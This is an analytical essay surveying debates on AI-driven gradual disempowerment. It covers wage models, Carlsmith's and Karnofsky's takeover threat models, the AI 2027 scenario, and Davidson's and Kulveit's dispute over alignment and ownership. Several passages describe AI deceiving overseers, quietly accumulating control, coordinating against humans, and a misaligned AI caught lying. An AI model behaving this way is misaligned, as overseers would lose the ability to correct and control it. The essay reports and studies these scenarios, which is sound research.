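| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, roughly in step with output |
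| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Kulveit and colleagues based their wage figure on the baseline AGI scenario. In the bout of automation scenario, AI never becomes able to do everything, but workers still go through years of very low pay. Wages recover when investment eventually makes machines plentiful enough for workers to be scarce again. If people lost political power during those years, the later recovery might not restore it.

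With the numbers Korinek and Suh use for their simulations, wages can grow forever if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. If automation is faster than that, wages stagnate at the low level. Below 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. These thresholds depend on illustrative values for saving and productivity, so they can't be used to judge how fast real AI can safely advance, but they show why the speed of automation can matter as much as how far it eventually goes.

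Korinek and Suh's basic model assumes that society can keep building machines forever. When they add something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages collapse even under business as usual. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 a worker earns no more than a machine. People can still do some tasks that machines can't, but the limited supply of land or minerals prevents society from building enough machines to keep workers scarce.

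### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Many economists have a second reason for optimism, which applies even if AI is better than people at everything. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is more productive in every industry, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to make. The same reasoning works for a person and a server. Suppose the server can write 20 contracts or answer 10 letters in an hour, and the person can write 1 contract or answer 5 letters. The server gives up two contracts for each letter it answers, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. She therefore has a comparative advantage in letters, and should answer them while the server writes contracts. Her five letters save the server half an hour, so an hour of her work is worth ten contracts, when she could have written only one herself.

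This protects her pay only while servers are scarce. If anyone can rent another server for 20 cents an hour, a letter costs two cents and an hour of her work is worth ten cents. She still has a comparative advantage in letters and still gains something by trading, but she can't live on ten cents an hour. Ricardo argued that trade brings gains, but neither he nor anyone else showed that the gains would be enough to live on.

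*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how wages could fall below subsistence if AI workers multiply faster than factories, roads and power stations. The economy would then have more capable workers than it could equip. AI systems and people would also compete for limited land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues note that if AI uses such resources more productively, it can outbid people for them, making necessities more expensive even as the economy grows.

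In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn in the long run if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at its present level while everything else expands. Energy, logistics and national security are probably bottlenecks. The arts, hospitality and perhaps even the work of judges may be supplementary. He finds that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise that work would hold back growth, but that people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

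People can still earn money in this economy. Employing a worker saves the computing power that would otherwise do her job, so her wage settles at the cost of that computing power. If it takes $8 of computing to replicate an hour of her hardest work, she earns $8. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than their replacement cost, because employers would automate those jobs if they had to pay more. As computing power grows, output grows with it but wages don't, so the labour share falls towards zero.

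Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all existing computers together perform about 10²¹, and that computers could perhaps reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. On these numbers, all human brains together still have at least tens of thousands of times the computing power of all machines, so the labour share has a long way to fall. But if computing power ever came near the upper figure, people's contribution would be too small to appear in any statistics.

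Restrepo's most reassuring result is that workers as a group end up earning at least as much in total as they did before AI. They could always withdraw to an area without AI and produce what they used to, and in a competitive market they would earn no less by staying. But the earlier economy in his comparison has no computing power at all, so wages could still fall far below their level just before AI reached the last tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model too, wages fall back to the level they would have had if no task had ever been automated. People who withdrew would also have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AI to increase the supply of such resources.

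He also finds that how workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each discovery as soon as it works. Workers whose skill is still needed can then earn a large premium, which vanishes when AI masters the last task they can do. The occupation here plays the same role as the product in the ten-task example.

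### Pay and leverage come apart

People's pay and their power over the economy are easy to confuse because they have moved together for most of history, but they separate in both of these models, in opposite directions. When wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, workers are poor but collectively indispensable, because some tasks still need people and output would fall to zero if everyone stopped working. In Restrepo's model, workers may be comfortable and employed, yet growth would barely change if half of them stopped working, which is what his title refers to.

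Indispensable workers can use their position only if they act together, which is harder when wages have collapsed. In the eleven-task economy, the ten workers on the last task can stop all production by walking out together. But if only one refuses to work, the employer loses very little, and the other nine need the money. Unions have always faced this problem, and AI would make it worse because workers displaced from other tasks would compete for the few jobs left.

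A high labour share may also go to a small number of people. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, other workers' share of national income would rise from a third to a half, and their pay would rise by nearly 80%. The labour share would fall only from two thirds to a half, but people who had done cognitive work would earn nothing until they found other work. Many would retrain, which would bring the other workers' pay back down. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, an ever smaller group of superstars can earn ever higher wages while most of the workforce loses out. A government that needs only a few thousand irreplaceable specialists can pay them very well and ignore everyone else.

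People might keep some jobs because customers or voters want a human in them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after AI can do everything. The research organisation Forethought is more doubtful. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, it expects demand for human-made goods to slow the fall in labour's share of income but not prevent it. Other goods will stay scarce and compete for the same money, and people who watch a human performance give up time they could spend on something AI may have made far better. Restrepo goes further and doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether a parent would really choose a human doctor for a sick child over a much better AI one. His doubt seems right for medicine, but a defendant might reasonably want a human judge even if the machine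 made fewer mistakes.

A falling labour share does not have to make workers poorer, either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it could raise pay. People who own shares in the machines can also live on the profits, as Norwegians benefit from a national fund built on oil money. But workers mostly buy such assets out of their wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models their saving as a fixed fraction of labour income, so it stops when that income does. If wages peak shortly before they collapse, the best time for workers to buy a stake is while their wages are still high, when few people feel they need one.

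Most economic models stop at income, but a few also cover politics. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) observes that people learn much of what they know about the world at work, and that employers divide up work to make production efficient, not to inform voters. Specialists learn one narrow area, while coordinators learn how the parts fit together. The political effect of AI therefore depends on whose work it takes. Automating specialists' tasks may move more people into jobs that teach them how things connect, while automating coordinators' tasks may make citizens worse at judging what their government does, even with everyone still employed and the labour share perhaps unchanged.

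The economist Gilles Saint-Paul models automation, income and political influence together. In his model, oligarchs favour different policies depending on what they sell. Sellers of luxuries want to preserve a middle class that can buy them, while sellers of necessities are more willing to support automation with little redistribution, because even poor people buy necessities. On this account, ordinary people's fate could depend on which group of oligarchs prevails, and their remaining leverage as workers would be only one of several influences on it.

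Democratic rights might protect people who no longer have economic leverage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, is less confident. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she describes an elite with AI workforces so fast and capable that elections, courts and the threat of strikes still exist but no longer restrain it. Her scenario requires AI to do the elite's own work extremely well, including the work of getting around the law, but not everyone else's.

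The bottleneck argument also doesn't distinguish between tasks that carry authority and tasks that don't. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Electricians and carers might win high pay by striking, but that wouldn't give them back decisions already handed to AI.

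## The case that a sudden takeover would come first

Replacing people across a whole economy probably takes years, and a slow loss of control can finish only if nothing interrupts it. Many researchers accept that gradual disempowerment is possible, but expect AI able to seize power to arrive before the gradual process gets very far. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment a major problem with no good solution, yet thinks things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically". Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, guesses in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

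Some people guess the opposite. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter gave about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power, and about 10% to a direct takeover by AI. The 40% includes one of the outcomes that Davidson thinks more likely, so he and the commenter may disagree less than they seem to from their numbers.

### What an AI needs in order to seize power

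The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), focuses on AI with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, hacking, and military or political strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of how the world works. The third is strategic awareness, which means having a model good enough to predict what would happen if the AI gained or lost power over people. For example, it could predict about as well as a person the effects of having more computing power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

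An AI could have all three properties and still be bad at nursing or comedy. Carlsmith requires neither human-level AI nor superintelligence, and the capabilities can be spread across many smaller systems. But he deliberately set the threshold low, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening even together. Outperforming the best individual is much easier than outperforming a government or company whose many people have good technology, including AI that helps them. He doubts that any single threshold is both necessary and sufficient for a takeover.

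Many jobs don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith's examples include translation and classifying proteins, and specialised machines may suit factories better. An economy could therefore automate much of its work without creating any AI that might try to seize power. But people lose control of the economy and the state only when AI also does the work of executives, generals and ministers, which is hard to do without planning or an understanding of power. If gradual disempowerment were nearly complete, society would almost certainly be using AI with all three properties.

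Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect people to stop a slow failure in which no AI seeks power. Such AIs can do harm only with the power they already have, and they won't resist when people try to take it away. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity, though competition between countries is one possible reason.

### Winning by numbers

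Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that a takeover doesn't require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines AI that can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever develops it already has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.

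Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. Three hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer.

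Karnofsky assumes that the copies would cooperate against people, because he wants to show only that they could win if they did. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. People could switch off the computers, but he thinks such a large population would probably find a way to prevent this.

The number of AI copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, there would be 3 million copies rather than 300 million. That is still more than any company employs, but too few to rival humanity. Needing less computing also makes AI cheaper to run and so more competitive with human workers. Lower running costs would therefore speed up gradual disempowerment, but they would also make it easier for AI to take over by force of numbers.

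A sudden takeover may require a narrower range of AI abilities than gradual disempowerment, because an AI doesn't have to write better songs or be a fairer judge than people to seize power. Karnofsky argues that AI no smarter than people might be enough for a takeover, although people often assume that it would need superintelligence and that slow disempowerment would need only modest AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of gradual disempowerment ends with AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. But a takeover also needs AI systems that can overcome human resistance together and have goals that lead them to try.

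### Why AI research might go first

Even if a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control require similarly capable AI, the takeover could come first if companies use the best AI for AI research rather than for other work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed this possibility on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. AI companies understand their own work better than they understand other industries, and their researchers are among the highest-paid knowledge workers, so replacing them would save a lot of money. Many of the companies' leaders also expect automated research to produce better AI, which would then do better research. They have much less reason to automate other work, such as writing a consultancy's reports.

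AI companies could widen the gap between themselves and everyone else by using more of their computing power for research. Greenblatt roughly guessed that OpenAI used a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. Once AI could do the research, he suggested, a company might use a fifth to run its AI researchers, three fifths for their experiments and a fifth for training. That would leave almost nothing for customers. Prices would rise, and the remaining buyers might be businesses such as high-frequency trading firms, which already pay enormous salaries.

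AI could therefore become less competitive with human workers even as it becomes more capable. Suppose a firm pays $5 an hour for AI that does the work of a $30-an-hour clerk. If AI companies then bid up the price of the same computing to $50 an hour, the firm saves money by rehiring the clerk, even though the AI has improved. Greenblatt thought automation in some professions might level off or even reverse, although he didn't predict a reversal. The effect is strongest if AI advances quickly while computing is scarce. Slower progress would give companies time to build more data centres, and the rest of the economy would then automate more smoothly.

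Rapid progress inside AI companies also gives everyone else less time to react. Carlsmith expects the first AI systems that seek power to be fairly weak and easy to catch, and thinks these early failures should worry people. If much more capable systems follow within months, governments and researchers have little time to learn from the early failures. More capable AI is also better at predicting which behaviour people will catch. Fewer incidents might therefore mean that developers have solved the problem or that the AI has got better at hiding it.

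### The order of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows this process month by month at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI is best at AI research, and the company often keeps its strongest models for its own use. The scenario has two endings, and the table follows the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival.

| Date | Inside the company | Outside the company |
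|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% | People automate routine parts of their jobs |
| January 2027 | A new model can triple the pace, and the company withholds it | Junior programmers face a job market in turmoil |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher make a year's progress each week | The public can use a cheaper version of the previous model |
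| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI despite signs that it is misaligned | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 |
| 2028 | AI controls the company's computing, and people almost always approve its recommendations | AI spreads through the economy, government and armed forces |
| 2029 | American and Chinese AI systems agree on a joint successor that serves neither country's people | Most people live on a generous basic income or only pretend to do their jobs |
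| Mid-2030 | No human oversight remains | AI kills almost everyone |

December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. Two months earlier, people still do most remote work, and unemployment is within its historical range. Workers as a group still have a great deal of economic leverage, but no say in whether one company keeps using one AI system.

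In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI makes itself useful rather than openly seizing power in 2027, when people could probably still switch it off. Officials come to rely on its advice, and the United States and China, each fearing the other's weapons, give AI more control of their own. AI directs human workers in building factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Tasks that AI can't yet do can therefore hold up a takeover too, because AI that got rid of people while they still ran the power stations and chip factories would eventually stop working.

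*AI 2027* includes more than two years in which people hand over the economy, the army and the government, and for most of that time their lives improve. To someone living through it, this would look a lot like gradual disempowerment. But the AI in *AI 2027* can already deceive its overseers and encourages the handover on purpose, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account competition drives the handover and no AI has to plan it.

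The scenario's speed depends on a guess about research bottlenecks. In March 2027, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments need scarce computing power and people still have to choose which to run. By September, better AI has raised the speed-up to about fiftyfold. If research judgement proved hard to automate, the speed-up might stay near fourfold, which would give the rest of society much longer to respond. By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid acceleration had moved from 2027 to 2028, though 2027 remained his most likely year.

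In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, outside experts join the safety team, and the company shuts down the misaligned AI after catching it in contradictory lies. The AI is equally capable in both endings up to the vote. So in Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, AI can reach a dangerous level of capability without a takeover following, and much depends on people's decisions.

### How long a halfway state could last

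In part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes people losing control by pursuing measurable goals. He agreed in the comments that a robot takeover would probably follow, perhaps about a year later. He wrote about the earlier period because he thinks it contains the last moments when people could act to prevent disaster, and that it is far too late once robot armies are killing people. To show how brief that period might be, he wrote that if AI has surrounded the sun with machines by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

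Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, replied that halfway states are unstable. If AI is fairly well aligned, people will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as apps that maximise clicks. If people have already lost the power to undo such harms, they will lose nearly all control over the future. He allowed one exception, when several centres of power are closely balanced. For example, AI might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army stayed under human control, and the three could coexist.

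Another commenter doubted that partly aligned AI would rescue people so easily. If people asked it to solve alignment, it might pursue the wrong goal in that work too. People would be safe if they could check its solutions, but if checking were that easy, they could probably have supervised the AI in the first place.

Shulman's argument also applies better to Christiano's scenario than to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. He assumes that people with well-aligned AI will use it to fix what has gone wrong, but in gradual disempowerment, competition can prevent that. Better alignment would let a firm give its AI clearer orders, but the firm might still order it to replace the staff. AI could help rivals negotiate an agreement to stop, though they would have to want one and trust each other to keep it.

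### Slow erosion as the first stage of a takeover

Gradual disempowerment and a sudden takeover could both happen. In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one of them wrote that they were interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely, as races between AI developers do. AI needs less capability to seize power once people have put it in charge of factories, money and weapons, as in Christiano's 2021 story. Carlsmith points out that automated infrastructure is much easier for AI to control than infrastructure that needs human workers, who can refuse to cooperate.

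Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that AI could take over by either of two routes without being very superhuman. The United States and China could build robot armies to compete with each other, and the robots could then seize power. Or, in what he called "the most plausible story of all", AI could behave well and quietly keep control of the situation while people gave it everything it needed.

A simple model shows how deployment can make a takeover possible sooner. Suppose AI that runs no important infrastructure needs 100 points of capability to take over, and each percentage point of infrastructure it runs lowers that requirement by one point. Capability and deployment both start at zero. If AI gains 40 points of capability and starts running another 10% of the infrastructure each year, a takeover becomes possible after two years, when AI runs only 20% of it. If capability rises by 2.5 points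 a year instead and deployment continues at the same pace, a takeover becomes possible after eight years, when AI runs 80%. Without any deployment, the slower AI would need forty years.

The level of capability AI needs for a takeover might not fall so steadily in practice. Carlsmith expects that by then people will have much better tools, including other AI, for detecting and stopping dangerous AI, so deploying trustworthy systems could make a takeover harder. Karnofsky thinks this protection would fail if the protective and dangerous AI systems had more in common with each other than with people.

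AI that could take over might choose not to. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that the AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. Today's world leaders could cause global chaos by all launching coups at once, but they don't. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without needing much coordination. Ngo thought AI systems would find it difficult to cooperate in a takeover if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

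Wei Dai also described a case in which AI systems never need to turn on people. If they expect to end up controlling almost everything anyway, they have no reason to risk a fight over the little that people still hold. Disempowerment could then stay gradual to the end, even though the systems had long been capable of a sudden takeover.

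## The case that alignment and ownership matter more than capability

If AI runs a country's factories and ministries, its people may have lost control, or the AI may still be working for them. Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the AI's capability doesn't determine which is true. In his view, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding the power that everyone else has lost. So however competitive AI becomes, that alone would not be enough to cause gradual disempowerment. He guessed that gradual disempowerment was about a tenth as likely as the alternatives, counting only cases in which developers have solved alignment and all humans, including the most powerful, still lose control.

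### Owners, audiences and office-holders

Davidson answers Kulveit and colleagues on the economy, culture and the state in turn. If AI does all the work, wages disappear and income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have their AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could keep adding copies until pay fell to the cost of the computing each copy needs, leaving the AI nothing to save. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax away more than half of it and give the money to people. Competition might force an owner to stop supervising her investments, but Davidson sees no reason it would force her to give up the proceeds.

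Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" supports a similar conclusion. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, people with similar resources and equally capable aligned AI could do too. People who started with half of the world's resources would therefore end up with about half. The assumption could fail, for example, because people are more fragile than software. An AI could threaten to release a deadly disease, and people would have no equivalent threat. Even if the assumption is true, it offers little to people who start with no savings.

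In culture, AI might make most songs and films, but people with money would still decide what to pay for. Some would get hooked on harmful material, as some already do on short videos. Davidson expects them to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy people who are flourishing. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

He finds it hardest to see how the heads of governments and leading AI companies would lose power. There may be only a few dozen of them, and they would be warned by truthful AI advisers better than any human expert. Because the loss would be slow, they would also have time to agree on limits. Handing decisions to aligned AI might even give them more control, since it could carry out their wishes more competently than people do.

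The remaining risk is oligarchy, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents as half of a dilemma. Misaligned AGI could disempower everyone, while aligned AGI would give the people who control it more power than any existing technology, and probably nobody deserves that much trust. A citizen with no shares and no office might not care much whether twenty people had gained the influence she lost or no one had. Davidson's argument therefore bears more on who would lose control than on whether the danger remains.

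### Whom the AI serves

Jan Kulveit replied that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen. If it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, he agrees that the problem goes away. Davidson thinks that even with the weaker kind of alignment, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

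AI that a government buys will probably serve the government as an institution, not necessarily its leaders. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation is often closer to its servant than its master. For example, the trustees of a pension fund might tell their AI to earn the highest return that the fund's rules allow. If the AI then buys companies that are replacing the fund's own members in their jobs, a trustee who objects may find that the rules support the purchase.

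Kulveit describes two possibilities for the American government. If its AI serves the state, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, leaving no human with much real power. If its AI serves the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, or why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. His objection is a good one for a government with clear purposes and few rivals, but it less clearly applies to one that needs its AI to keep up with another country's.

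David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, thinks leaders might see the loss of control coming and accept it. Someone could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Each person who took such a deal would gain an immediate advantage, which would push others to take one too. Davidson replied that this still involves misalignment, because the leader could have handed control to an AI that represented her interests. Krueger's deeper objection is that the safest AI may perform much worse than the alternatives, so most organisations could use something else even if developers knew how to align AI.

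Property also depends on the state. Davidson points out that it always has, but losing it would matter more without wages. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also worked on the paper, observed that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year. This would help a little, but a government could still repeal the law protecting the investments.

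Owners can also miss out on new wealth without anyone taking their property. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly failed to share in the wealth that followed. When he gave the interview, ordinary investors could not invest directly in AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI. One commenter in the online discussion replied that rules limiting who can invest restrict AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who can invest, as Davidson expects.

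Kulveit argues that consumers get their tastes from culture rather than starting with fixed ones. His example is anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have very little money but influence political debate in America, including the opinions of some of its richest people. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems producing culture, which weakens the comparison. But this reply depends on what the owners want, since a company that earns money from clickbait has no reason to tell its AI to stop making it.

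### How kings lost their power

British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, as they have since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in taxes and could spend the revenue, while today's king has almost no say. Kulveit uses the example to show that formal power can remain after real power has gone. Duvenaud says the change was very gradual, and that the important decisions moved to Parliament and the free press.

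One commenter objected that the British monarchy lost its power to Parliament through a great deal of bloodshed. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. After the American colonists had rebelled and the French had executed Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to give up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. On this account, the equivalent for AI would be machines seizing some countries by force and the others surrendering peacefully, which would require AI capable of a takeover.

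The same commenter thought persuasion also played a part. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and aristocrats read Voltaire because nobody on their own side was as witty. AI might remove that scarcity of talent. Even if only 1% of the AI producing culture took humanity's side, its work might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

The objection seems right about the history. The kings also lost power to rivals who wanted it, and AI that doesn't seek power would not be such a rival. The example therefore fits power passing between groups of people better than it fits humans losing power altogether. But it also counts against Davidson, because Charles I and Louis XVI had wealth, office and advisers, and still lost. Duvenaud himself expects people's control of the state to weaken gradually until much of the army is automated, and then something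 faster to happen, such as a coup.

### Too capable for a slow failure

If Davidson is right, more capable AI could make gradual disempowerment less likely. An AI that can process a ministry's casework, but can't predict what will happen once the ministry no longer needs people, might replace the staff without warning anyone. A more capable AI could do the same work, explain the danger to the minister and help her negotiate an agreement with other countries. The slow-failure scenario would then have both a lower and an upper limit on capability, since AI would have to be good enough to replace people but not good enough, or not trusted enough, to help them stop the process.

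Like Carl Shulman, Davidson doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long, because people would use it to improve alignment. He adds that millions of superintelligent systems could work on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed during the years that gradual disempowerment takes. He allows that AI might neither help with this work nor sabotage it, but thinks people would probably notice. Partial alignment might still last if alignment gets harder as AI takes on more complicated work, or if companies prefer AI that flatters their customers over AI that tells them the truth.

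The upper limit also depends on timing. Duvenaud describes a race in which people's influence falls while the ability to coordinate rises. Suppose people lose 10% of their present influence each year and need at least half of it to secure a worldwide agreement to protect them. AI that makes such an agreement possible after four years arrives in time, but after six years it is too late, and other parties may use it to make an agreement without them.

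A sudden jump in capability could help if the AI were aligned. Duvenaud thinks things would probably go well if everyone got much better AI on the same day, asked it what to do for the good of humanity and followed the advice. Instead, he expects better AI to spread gradually and reach powerful people first, and he expects most of them to use it for their own interests.

The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that unwise people would get wise advice from AI at all, an idea he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela, and he imposed them anyway. Religious fundamentalists would avoid an AI known for changing believers' minds. Developers could build AI that pushes people towards wiser choices whether or not they ask, but then the developers, or the AI, would be deciding what counts as wise. (How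 readily people follow AI advice in practice is a separate matter.)

Very good AI might also protect people's welfare without protecting their control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no competitors and a correct understanding of human welfare could still find it rational to leave people with authority in name only. It compares this to the mild, protective government that Alexis de Tocqueville feared would keep citizens in "perpetual childhood". If that is right, the upper limit applies to outcomes that people would hate, but perhaps not to disempowerment itself.

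### When each adviser has one client

The upper limit is weakest when competition causes the problem, because an adviser that faithfully serves one side can make things worse for both. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to keep people in command of their armed forces, and each scores the possible outcomes out of 10.

| | The other country keeps people in command | The other country hands over to AI |
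|---|---|---|
| Keep people in command | 8 | 0 |
| Hand over to AI | 10 | 3 |

Handing over scores higher whatever the other country does, so each adviser recommends it, and both countries end up with 3 when they could have had 8. A cleverer adviser would give the same advice. Duvenaud's real examples include the First World War, which many people could see coming but could not prevent.

Davidson answers that the countries would face this choice repeatedly. If each keeps people in command only as long as the other does, a country that breaks the agreement gains 2 points in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. Because there are so few leading countries and companies, he expects them to manage to cooperate. His answer works if each side can detect cheating and the first year's advantage isn't large enough for the cheater to win outright. Krueger adds that they would have to agree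 on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and that there is no clearly correct way to divide them.

Krueger describes a simpler model in which two groups compete for power. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B tells its AI the same, but requires that its people stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A wins and that A's people lose control. One critic replied that B's AI could pursue power just as effectively while letting people decide what the power is eventually used for, and could keep them alive using few resources. Staying in charge would then put B at almost no disadvantage.

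The critic also worked out what B would lose if alignment were still unsolved. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and whoever finishes first takes everything. Without delays, B has a 50% chance of winning. If B stops for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which has a one in three chance. If the alignment work succeeds half the time, B's chance of winning with aligned AI is one in six. The critic thinks B would take this loss only once, whereas Krueger expects a trade-off between safety and performance for as long as the competition lasts.

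Even a perfectly aligned AI doesn't remove that trade-off if its owner can't tell it is aligned, because checking takes time and a rival can skip it. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, note that less supervised AI can act faster than its closely supervised competitors, as already happens to a limited extent in high-frequency trading.

When people compete inside a country, it also matters who has an AI adviser. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens use AI that could organise effective opposition to the government, so officials might have AI that follows any order while everyone else has a restricted version. Rose Hadshar, in her interview with Qureshi, supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A court or parliament could then check what the executive's AI recommends, though the branches could all still agree to keep up with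 a foreign rival.

Besides their own advisers, rivals would need an AI that both sides could inspect and trust to enforce an agreement. Building one is difficult because a country would have to expose its AI's code and training data to a rival's experts, or to a rival's AI that it can't yet trust either. Shulman has suggested that the United States and China could eventually give such a system the military power to hold them both to a deal. Duvenaud favours developing tools of this kind, but warns that AI systems would be able to use them more easily than people could, and might use them to coordinate with each other.

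## The case that adoption sets the pace

A ministry can't lose control to AI that it hasn't started using. Some researchers doubt that organisations will quickly put useful AI to work. They think AI can already do much more than organisations ask of it, so the pace of a slow failure depends mainly on how fast firms and governments reorganise, and better models would speed it up less than most people expect. Most arguments about slow failure rest on the assumption that adoption will be quick, and focus on what AI can do or whom it serves.

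### Four stages, each with its own speed

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out the best-known version of this view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use the product. Diffusion happens as use spreads and people change their habits, jobs and rules to suit it. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when large numbers of law firms start using the tool.

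Speeding up one stage does little to shorten the others. Suppose a new model takes two years to develop, a medical product that uses it takes another two, and hospitals need fifteen years to reorganize their work around the product. Halving the model's development time would save one year out of nineteen.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the later stages are slow, besides AI's unreliability. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI can't learn it by reading. Privacy rules stop firms from pooling what they learn, so each may have to repeat the same experiments. Where mistakes can do harm, trials can grow only gradually. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game does no harm, while driverless cars took more than two decades. Test scores can hide these obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam,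 but much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing court filings, has no single correct answer.

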